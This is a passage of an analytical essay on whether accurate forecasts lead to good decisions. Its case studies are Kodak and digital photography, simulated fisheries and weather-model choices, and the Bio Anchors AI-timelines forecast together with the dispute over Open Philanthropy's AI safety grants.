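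The incentive problem arises when q is above 75% and managers still resist. Someone whose pay depends only on film profits gains nothing from a switch, however likely the customer is to leave. Good evidence of this problem would be bonuses tied to film profits, or proposals that managers rejected because they would hurt film, even though they would have helped the company. Waybright's print service may be one such proposal, though nobody can say whether it would have made money. Shih's division provides a rough test of this explanation. He says it was free of the film business's assets and habits from the mid-1990s until 2003, when Kodak merged it with consumer film. It won market share but barely broke even, which suggests that by then the market was a bigger obstacle than the film managers.

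Other companies' results do not suggest that Kodak missed a good option. Digital camera makers with no film business to protect mostly did not earn profits like Kodak's old ones, and Shih notes that Sony and Panasonic had similar trouble when televisions became digital. In the mid-1990s Fisher also tried to sell the whole company, talking to Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble among others, but found no buyer. Either the price was too high or outsiders also saw no way to save the company.

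Fujifilm is the best counterexample. It applied its skill in chemistry to other products, including cosmetics and drugs, and survived. Kodak had tried something similar in 1988, when it bought the drug company Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, hoping among other things to find medicines among the 500,000 compounds it had developed for film. In 1993 a Wall Street critic of the purchase conceded that new drugs were almost ready. But the debt had become too heavy, and in 1994 Kodak sold Sterling in pieces for about $6.2 billion, which was more than it had paid, not counting interest and research. Kodak sold Sterling to concentrate on photography and digital imaging, as people who accuse it of ignoring the forecast say it should have done.

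Barabba thinks Kodak could have developed its own digital cameras faster, bought companies with leading technology, appointed managers who understood it and led the mass market. He assumes that leading the market would have been enough, but Kodak led it in the United States in 2004 and 2005, and this did not save the company. Leading earlier might have been more profitable, but in 1991 a digital camera cost $20,000 and there was no mass market to lead. His more general proposal, that companies should keep rechecking the assumptions behind a big decision, is easier to defend. In 1991, ten years after the study, the price of digital cameras was a clear sign that film would last longer than expected.

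### What the bankruptcy can prove

The fair comparison for Kodak's results is with the best option it had, though critics tend to compare them with its own past. Suppose a film business is worth 100 if digital cameras never arrive. If they do arrive, it is worth 30 if it carries on as before, 35 if it moves heavily into digital cameras, and 40 if it uses film's profits to enter other industries. A perfect forecast is worth 10 to the managers, because they can choose 40 instead of 30. The business still loses 60, and outsiders will blame the managers for that loss.

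A single failure is even weaker evidence of a bad response than usual when most companies that respond well also fail. To use invented figures, if companies in Kodak's position failed 70% of the time after responding well and 90% of the time after responding badly, one bankruptcy would raise the chance that the response was bad only from 50% to 56%. Anyone who thinks the bankruptcy proves that Kodak responded badly has to believe that a well-run Kodak would very probably have survived. Fujifilm's survival is some evidence for that belief, though it is only one company.

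The bankruptcy also came more than thirty years and five changes of chief executive after Sony's demonstration. It is more directly relevant to Kodak's later bet on printers, which people can judge by what was known at the time. Analysts at Lehman Brothers had argued that Kodak needed its own inkjet technology because ink was one of the few products with margins like film's. When Kodak priced its printers about $50 above its rivals' and its ink at half the price, other analysts doubted that customers would pay more upfront to save on ink, or that a niche product could succeed in a business that depended on scale. Those doubts would have been reasonable even if the printers had sold.

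## Better predictions and worse decisions in fisheries and weather

Kodak had an accurate forecast of digital photography and perhaps no good way to use it. People can also act on an accurate forecast exactly as decision theory recommends and still do worse than they would have with a less accurate one. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated fisheries. Boettiger programmed the fish populations himself, so he knew how they actually behaved and could manage the same fishery under different models, which nobody can do with a real one.

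In one simulation, a manager wants to protect cormorants while people catch striped bass and river herring. Cormorants and bass both eat herring. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and has to fix the amount of fishing at the start. The simulated ecosystem has three competing species of herring, and both of the manager's models treat them as one. One model gets the rest of the food web roughly right. It accurately forecast a steady decline in the numbers of bass and cormorants far into the future, but the policy based on it achieved only 38% of the best possible result. The other model also leaves out the link between bass and herring. It predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, with the real numbers well outside its stated range, but the policy based on it was almost the best possible.

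### A fishery with one species

To find out how this can happen, Boettiger turned to a simpler fishery with a single species. Each year the manager counts the fish and sets a limit on the catch, aiming for the most valuable total catch over time. The manager has two models, one of a large, fast-growing population and one of a smaller, slow-growing population. An earlier manuscript, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations. If Y is the stock left in the water after fishing, in arbitrary units, the expected growth by the following year is

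- 2Y(1 − Y/16) in the fast-growth model,
- 0.5Y(1 − Y/10) in the slow-growth model,
- 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10) in the simulated fishery itself.

The manager does not know the last equation, and neither model has the same form.

Boettiger derived the catches from each model by stochastic dynamic programming, which finds the catch at each stock size that earns the most over time if the model is right. For a fishery like this one, that means leaving a fixed stock in the water each year and catching the rest. The fixed stock is roughly the size at which the population grows fastest.

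He scored the forecasts over 100 simulated runs of 100 years each, with and without fishing. A forecast lost points for missing the actual stock and for being vague. The scoring rule was "proper", meaning forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. The slow-growth model had clearly better scores in both cases.

The equations show roughly what happens under each policy, ignoring random variation and a 1% yearly discount on future catches.

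| | Fast-growth model | Slow-growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Stock the policy leaves in the water | 8 | 5 |
| Predicted stock a year later | 16 | 6.25 |
| Actual stock a year later | 9.64 | 5.63 |
| Predicted yearly catch | 8 | 1.25 |
| Actual yearly catch | 1.64 | 0.63 |

The fast-growth model overestimates next year's stock by more than 6 units, while the slow-growth model is off by about 0.6. But the fast-growth model correctly implies that the simulated fishery grows fastest at a stock of 8, which is all the manager needs to know. The slow-growth model puts peak growth at a stock of 5, so a manager who relies on it overfishes every year and catches less than half as much as one who relies on the fast-growth model.

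Learning from experience reduced the value of the catch. Boettiger began with a manager who was 99% sure of the fast-growth model and updated that belief each year by comparing forecasts with counts. After one year, the manager was almost certain that the slow-growth model was right. The total catch was worth 58% less than if the manager had kept using the fast-growth model. When the manager had 42 models to learn from, the catch was worth 32% less.

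The manager gets little warning of the mistake because heavy fishing keeps the stock at a size where it grows slowly, which makes the fishery look naturally unproductive. Boettiger writes that the catches would also match the slow-growth model's predictions, but under the 2021 equations they would be only about half as large as predicted. One poor year could be bad luck, but after ten, a manager should suspect that neither model is right.

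Choosing the slow-growth model was still a reasonable decision if the manager had only these two models and their records. The manager could not have told from those records that the fast-growth model had its peak in the right place, and Boettiger picked its parameters knowing the answer. The conflict between accuracy and results also depends on both models being wrong. The true equation would have forecast at least as well as either model and earned as much as the fast-growth one.

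Boettiger recommends considering a wider range of models and, sometimes, trying an action that is not the best choice under any of them. For example, if the manager cut the catch until the stock recovered to 8, the slow-growth model would predict growth of 0.8, but the manager would see about 1.64. Such experiments have drawbacks, and he does not claim they are always worthwhile.

Models are still useful for managing fisheries. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) compared models with people who managed simulated fisheries by judgment alone, and the models usually did better. When the models failed, the cause was almost always overfishing. Even a model of exactly the right form could do worse than human intuition if past catches had all been similar, because the data then varied too little to estimate the model's parameters well.

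### Weather models that change places

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) looks for a similar mismatch in weather forecasts for Europe in 2021. It compares Arches, a machine-learning model, with IFS ENS, the conventional physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each model produces 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead. A decision-maker can use these to work out the average cost of each action and choose the cheapest.

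A forecast has decision calibration if the costs people expect when they use it match the costs they actually pay. Suppose a fruit grower who follows the forecast expects frost to cost an average of $300 a night, including both protection and lost fruit. If the real average is also $300, the forecast is calibrated for that grower's decision, even if it predicts summer afternoons poorly. Raeth and Ludwig call the difference between expected and actual cost the cost gap. They also compared the actual costs, because a vague forecast can predict a grower's costs correctly but do little to reduce them.

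The simulations covered three kinds of decision. Growers decided whether to protect crops from frost, with the temperature that kills the crop ranging from −4°C to 4°C. Public authorities decided whether to protect people from heat, with thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. Wind-farm operators promised an amount of power in advance and paid a penalty if they fell short. The two weather models scored similarly on standard measures of accuracy, but which one led to better decisions depended on the task.

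| Decision | Cost gap with Arches, compared with IFS ENS | Actual costs with Arches |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, hardy crops, 15 days ahead | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, sensitive crops, 15 days ahead | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high thresholds, 10 days ahead | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | small differences in both directions | slightly lower |

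So a grower with hardy plants would do better with Arches and a grower with delicate ones with IFS ENS, even though both face the same kind of decision on the same nights. The ranking for heat also varied by region, with Arches doing better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that the models performed more similarly on wind power because operators choose among many levels of output, so errors at almost any wind speed matter.

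Raeth and Ludwig used real forecasts but hypothetical decision-makers. They made up the costs because they could find no published ones for such decisions, and the percentages in the table are the largest differences among many settings. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which may explain part of the difference. The changes in ranking are therefore better evidence than the exact percentages.

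### Errors near the point of decision

As with Ana and Ben, a decision depends on errors near the point where the best action changes, while accuracy scores average errors over all situations. For the fruit grower, that point is a temperature near freezing. In the fishery, it is the stock size at which catching another fish becomes worth more than leaving it in the water. The fast-growth model got that stock size right, although it was wrong about almost everything else.

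Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, describe a hypothetical agriculture minister who chooses a rain model for its small average error. Farmers want to harvest on dry days, but the model often predicts a little drizzle on days that turn out completely dry. This hardly affects its average error, because the model distinguishes well between light, medium and heavy rain. But it predicts more than twice as many wet days as there are, which leaves the farmers few days to harvest. Several leading AI weather models have the same fault.

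Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, compared the official thunderstorm forecasts that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issued to the public with the automated forecasts its meteorologists start from. Over the tropical waters north of Australia, the official forecasts were better overall but worse for anyone whose threshold for acting was a probability between 22% and 29%. Meteorologists had regularly capped their forecasts just below 30% to fit a category called "thunderstorms possible". This helped people with thresholds of 30% or more at the expense of those with thresholds just below 30%.

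Loveday and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss from each forecaster's predictions at every action threshold, the probability at which someone would take a precaution. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for everyone who simply has to choose whether to take the precaution. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the threshold, and a single score doesn't show this. In a survey of machine learning research at three conferences, Flores and colleagues found that the most commonly reported score at two of them was accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, which is right only for someone whose threshold is 50%.

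### Forecasts and changed decisions

A better forecast doesn't help someone who would make the same decision without it. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, simulated nine junctions using traffic records from Xuancheng, China. Their traffic forecasts had errors about 4% smaller than predictions from historical averages. But when the system controlling the traffic lights used these forecasts, it caused 6.09% more queueing than when it assumed no more vehicles would arrive. The estimate is rough because there were only seven test days, and its range runs from 12.94% more queueing to 1.15% less.

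On the real traffic records, even exact knowledge of when vehicles would set out did not shorten the queues. Seven of the nine junctions had only one useful signal setting, so no forecast could change their signals. The control system's simplified model of how queues move may also have contributed. The system could use good information, though. In an artificial test where it had a real choice between two streams of traffic, knowing about future arrivals cut the measure it was designed to minimise by 61.5%.

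*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) proves that changed decisions can be better evidence of a forecast's usefulness than results. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the team's forecasts of the monsoon's start to 38 million farmers. Measuring harvests or income after one season would not show whether such forecasts help. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood and researchers send it to a random half of a million farmers. If the flood does not come, the experiment measures only the cost of the precautions. Adding more farmers would not solve this, because they would all have the same weather.

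Income can also be a misleading measure of a forecast's value, because people will pay to avoid ruin. In an example from the proof, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which has a 10% chance. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income, so losing everything hurts much more than paying the premium. Without a forecast, the farmer is better off uninsured, with an average income of 90 and an average satisfaction of 9. Suppose a forecast rules out drought 80% of the time and otherwise puts the chance at 50%. The farmer buys insurance only after the 50% warning. Average income falls to 89.7, but average satisfaction rises to 9.3. Someone who measured only income would wrongly conclude that the forecast had done harm.

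The case for judging forecasts by the decisions they change is that farmers switch plans when a forecast makes another plan look better. If the forecast is calibrated and accounts for what they already know, the new plan is better on average, whatever weather follows. Income depends on those same decisions and on many other things that vary, so a test based on decisions can detect a benefit at least as reliably as one based on income.

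The proof relies heavily on those two conditions. The drizzle forecasts would make many harvest plans worse, and the slow-growth model changed the fishery manager's catches for the worse. It is also hard to account for what farmers already know. In one region, the chance of the monsoon starting in the week after 26 June is 9% based on historical averages, but 42% once a farmer sees that it has not started yet. A forecast of 25% would look like an improvement on the average but still mislead the farmer. The number of changed decisions also doesn't show how much each farmer gained.

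### Decisions made once

The point about thresholds applies at least as strongly to a single decision as to a repeated one, because a single decision has only one threshold. But forecasters have rarely made enough forecasts near that threshold for anyone to check their accuracy there, so people rely instead on the forecasters' accuracy on other questions.

The sizes of these effects can't be applied to other decisions. Boettiger says his examples cannot show how common it is for a more accurate forecast to lead to a worse decision, and he thinks it is more likely where systems are complex, hard to observe and open to only a few kinds of action. Many one-off decisions by governments and companies fit that description, but nobody has measured how often it happens in them.

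The fishery's misleading feedback also depends on repetition. Its manager went wrong by trusting forecasts that did better than the alternative year after year. A government deciding once whether to vaccinate a whole country has no such record to be misled by, but it also has no second season in which to try a different policy. The flood example, however, applies directly to the government's case, because it also involves a single decision with a single result.

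A decision-maker can work out in advance which action would be best under each plausible model. If it is the same action under all of them, it does not matter which model is the most accurate. If the actions differ, it is worth finding out why before comparing forecast scores. One of the fishery manager's two models implied leaving 5 units of fish in the water and the other implied leaving 8, and the way to choose between them was to find out where growth peaked.

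## Bio Anchors and Open Philanthropy's grants

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. The forecast, known in the AI safety field as Bio Anchors, gave a median date of 2050. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she thought would require economic growth of 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. People in AI safety, which works to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, paid close attention to the forecast because Open Philanthropy was then the field's largest funder.

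AI has since advanced much faster than Cotra assumed, and most people who forecast transformative AI now expect it well before 2050. The main cause of the error is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the error led to worse grants, and people who knew Open Philanthropy well still disagree.

### How the forecast worked

Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when someone could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains this approach with diagrams. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

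Nobody knew how much a transformative model would need, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) Cotra made six comparisons with biology. She put the most weight on three that start from the human brain. She guessed that the model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The cost of training is then

FLOP per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

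The number of lessons depends on the size of the model. Cotra called the seconds per lesson the horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that handles customer service calls can learn from every few words, but one that has to plan like a person might need much longer lessons, because natural selection shaped human abilities over generations lasting years.

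With about 10¹⁵ lessons of one second each, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP, which matches Cotra's lowest estimate for a model of this kind. If each lesson took a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training would take about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Her other three comparisons were with the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation all animal brains have performed since neurons evolved.

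| Comparison | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for better methods to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Brain, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Brain, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra combined the six into a weighted average. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how fast better methods would reduce the amount needed. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her best guess was a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050.

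She also published cautious and aggressive versions of the forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results, which show how uncertain the forecast was.

| | Cautious | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### The input that failed

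Scott Alexander finds in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the model has held up well. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra expected, and has been fairly smooth. She was also close on how quickly companies would increase spending and how quickly computing would get cheaper.

Cotra was badly wrong about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 the best method could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score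 than on a broad goal that nobody can yet measure.

Later research showed that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on some tasks than on others. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and fast on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, but Cotra needed the rate of progress for the most advanced models.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in how efficiently it is used. The table compares its yearly growth under the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, with a later estimate based on Epoch AI's data. The 2.8 is their total divided by their figure for efficiency.

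| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to the medium-horizon estimate. That is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀ g years.

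| Assumption | Growth factor | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's total | 3.6 | 22 |
| Same, with AlexNet's rate of progress left as measured | 4.7 | 18 |
| Same, with the later estimate of efficiency | 8.3 | 13 |
| Later estimate of everything | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting efficiency alone removes almost nine of the ten years of difference. Cotra's decision to slow the AlexNet rate accounts for about four of those nine years, and the rest comes from relying on AlexNet at all. Her published date is later than this example suggests because growth eventually slows in her model, as spending reaches the limits of the economy and researchers run out of improvements.

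The amount of computation needed could still have caused an error of similar size. Alexander argues that it hardly mattered which comparisons Cotra included, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the medium-horizon estimate near the average. That holds for the average, but if the long horizon had been correct, the gap would have been about three and a half orders of magnitude wider, adding six years at Cotra's growth rate. The uncertainty she worried about most was therefore important, but she spent too little time on algorithmic progress, which caused the actual error. She said she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

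Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later pointed out that Cotra had used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, where a range would have been better. This made the model overconfident. A wider range would have given early dates more probability without requiring her to know the right answer.

In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model and got a date of 2030, compared with Davidson's 2043. But the correct date is still unknown. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett told a critic of the forecast that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable by Cotra's demanding definition, and gave his own median as 2045. People can already check the growth in effective compute, and Cotra was wrong about that by a factor of three a year.

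### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy had been wrong about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these "invalidly arrived-at beliefs were in control of funding". His examples were Bio Anchors and a report by Open Philanthropy's Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of disaster at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view and would affect MIRI's chances of getting money. He also accused the funder of publicly promoting these views at the expense of better ones.

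Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled large amounts of money or publicity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Evidence that staff disagreed with one another, or let dissenters speak, would not count.

He also said it would not count that Open Philanthropy had publicly allowed a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He compared this to a sinking ship where one passenger shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while a man in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. The man's caution makes the other passengers less likely to move.

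The complaint about publicity has some support. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative. A participant in the discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the funder, who took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, outsiders would have thought that people around the funder expected AI later than they did.

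On the other hand, Cotra wrote that her draft "does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view" and asked readers not to share its main charts widely. In 2024 Open Philanthropy denied having any institutional view on AI. These disclaimers don't answer Yudkowsky, since an organisation can act on an assumption it has never formally adopted. But before ChatGPT was released, Karnofsky had also warned publicly about a fast transition. In a letter that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared the situation to early January 2020, when people knew enough about Covid-19 to be highly alert but not enough to be sure.

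Yudkowsky's own dates were not clearly better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, though he said the bet wasn't very serious. He says his reply to Cotra was "You don't know, I don't know" and, if pressed, that her dates were too late. He was right about that, but he had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. Instead, the existing methods progressed faster than Cotra had assumed.

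The charge about risk is harder to judge because, while growth in effective compute can be measured, no one can yet score a forecast of whether AI will destroy humanity. By August 2022, Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief in 5%.

### The replies

Several people who knew the grantmaking commented on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that the organisation's typical view in 2020 was a median estimate of about 30 years until AI arrived and a 10% risk of ruin. But he did not think these beliefs much affected its grants for technical research. He argued that funders almost always want to act as if AI will come sooner and be more dangerous than they expect,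 because they can influence those cases most.

Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research, made the same argument in more detail. He had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than 10%. Many staff also believed in those shorter timelines and higher risks. He thought they would have made very different grants if they had simply done whatever was best for a distant and fairly safe arrival of AI.

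Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060 (Cold Takes, *AI Timelines*). He now puts it at more than 50% by about 2031 and accepts that his earlier dates may count as bad. But he denies that bad predictions imply bad decisions. He says a financial trader needs to know whether to buy or sell and how to limit the risk, and puts much less work into estimating every possible future price.

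Karnofsky also thinks some of the people who forecast AI timelines more accurately would have made worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted the funder to give money to almost anything that could plausibly absorb it. He does not wish he had followed either suggestion, even if transformative AI is only a year away.

Other replies addressed Yudkowsky's charge against "Oxford EAs" (effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good). Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill, another prominent effective altruist, remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.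 This shows that earlier dates were common among the funder's acquaintances, but not that they affected its spending, which Yudkowsky had asked about.

### Planning for an unlikely case

The defence depends on the claim that work does more good if AI comes early. An example with made-up numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a funder can pay for urgent work, such as testing models that companies are already building, or for patient work, such as training academics who will be senior in twenty years. A grant of the same size does this much good:

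| | AI comes by 2036 | AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 20 | 1 |
| Patient work | 2 | 4 |

With p as the chance that AI comes by 2036, urgent work is better when

20p + (1 − p) > 2p + 4(1 − p), or p > 14%.

At Cotra's best guess of 18%, urgent work does 4.4 units of good on average and patient work does 3.6. The funder should therefore choose urgent work, despite thinking it 82% likely that AI will come later. A funder who used 50% instead of 18% would make the same choice, so the error in the forecast would not change the decision.

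But if urgent work did only 10 units of good in the early case, the threshold would rise to 27%. A funder who gave early AI an 18% chance would then choose patient work, while one who gave it a 50% chance would choose urgent work, so Cotra's error would matter a great deal. The replies are therefore only as reliable as the staff's estimate of how much more they could achieve if AI came early.

That estimate is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that more time lets people build resources and understanding before the critical period. It still concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI is 2 to 10 years away. That supports some of the funder's reasoning, but in 2016 a date such as 2036 was 20 years away, well outside that range.

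*Enough about AI timelines* goes further than Karnofsky, arguing that a strong project should not depend on small changes in the forecast at all. This is sensible advice for choosing between projects, but a funder also has to decide how much to spend on AI compared with, say, global health. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI would probably have been a focus area even if he had thought the chance by 2036 was below 10%, but with a lower priority. A much higher estimate might therefore have led Open Philanthropy to spend more or hire sooner. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) lists "Hiring more aggressively" on global catastrophic risks among the organisation's lessons, which suggests that it had hired too slowly.

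### What the grants show

The largest early grant fits the defence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work. According to Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

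A funder that planned only for 2050 would have had little reason to pay so much for a few years' influence over OpenAI, then a two-year-old research group. The grant makes more sense as a bet that OpenAI might soon become important. It came three years before Bio Anchors, so Cotra's mistake cannot have caused it, although staff might have held similar views earlier.

However, this is the grant that critics are most likely to call harmful. Funding a laboratory that was trying to advance AI could have brought forward the danger that Open Philanthropy feared, and Hoffman thought the funder was also lending OpenAI its reputation. If the grant did harm in these ways, the mistake did not come from expecting AI too late, because someone who knew the exact date could have made the same grant for the same reason, or refused it to avoid speeding up AI development.

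Open Philanthropy also funded its critic MIRI, giving it $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). A grant that large to people with more alarming views counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's charge, though it was an eighth of what OpenAI got. One participant in the discussion also recalled an earlier MIRI grant for which the funder had considered anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million. It chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal it would send, a reason that has more to do with reputation than with timelines.

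Yudkowsky also cites Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. He says all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* had earlier made a similar complaint, that the funder seemed to be moving away from urgency just as the problem became urgent. The results are weak evidence about the grants, because judges can reward a good argument without accepting its conclusion and the contest took place after the period in dispute.

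The publication of Davidson's model is better evidence, because the model gave earlier dates than Bio Anchors. An engineer who worked on it says the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT was released. So Open Philanthropy was paying for research that contradicted Bio Anchors while Bio Anchors was still its best-known forecast. But the public did not see the result until early 2023, so it does not meet Yudkowsky's publicity test.

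The grants suggest that the 2050 median did not determine what kind of AI work Open Philanthropy funded. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would have spent more with a better forecast, or whether researchers who expected AI very soon gave up on applying.

### Doubts about what the money achieved

Yudkowsky thinks the funding did harm even where it was meant to prepare for early AI. He expects that if a funder tells researchers disaster is distant and unlikely but offers to pay for some papers just in case, it will attract people who don't take the danger seriously and teach the others what not to write. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question. To his frustration, they refused to answer so that grantees would not adopt the funder's beliefs. The refusal shows that staff knew about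 this risk, though grantees could still have guessed the funder's views from its published reports.

Karnofsky's influence at OpenAI is just as hard to measure. According to an answer in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, he encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but it is difficult to establish what any board member changed. The same answer rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. That seems right, but the grant could still have had bad effects, because without it OpenAI might have grown more slowly or had to accept money on worse terms.

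Technical research raises a similar question, since AI companies have their own reasons to want models they can understand and control. Some of the work Open Philanthropy paid for would probably have happened anyway, perhaps a few years later. Here the date of transformative AI matters for judging the result, because it affects how much the earlier start was worth. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes the early years of the field as frustrating, with little feedback for researchers.

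### Records that would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of recollections, many of them from people with reputations to protect. Karnofsky ran the programme, and Yudkowsky's institute competed for its money. Documents from 2016 to 2022 would be more useful than further recollections.

The most important records are the memos staff wrote before approving each grant. Readers who did not know how the grants had turned out could sort the memos by whether their reasoning depended on AI arriving within twenty years, then add up the grant money in each group. If most of it went to projects that made sense only if AI arrived later, Shlegeris's impression would be wrong. Karnofsky's plans for ten, five and three years should also exist in some form, and the budgets that followed would show whether those plans changed spending.

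One could test Yudkowsky's claim that Open Philanthropy crowded out better views by examining the applications it rejected. His case would be strong if staff often turned down projects for assuming AI would arrive too soon, or if applicants' drafts show that they moved their predicted dates later before applying. If such projects were rare or were rejected for other reasons, his case would be weak. The former grantee remembers few projects in 2020 that were ready to start and would have changed public opinion about AI.

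Records of how much Open Philanthropy planned to spend on AI would help show whether Cotra's forecast had limited that spending, which the grants alone don't show. Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT changed many people's views. If the planned budget rose sharply in those months because of her update, her previous forecast had probably been holding it down. An unchanged budget would be harder to interpret, because three months is a short time for a large organisation to change its plans, and the staff might already have been planning for early AI.

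One participant wished that people with confidential beliefs would publish hashes of them. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents but lets the author prove later that the document existed and has not changed. If the people who gave the private 2018 talk had done this, they could now show what they expected without having told anyone at the time.

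## AI 2027 and the people who planned around short timelines

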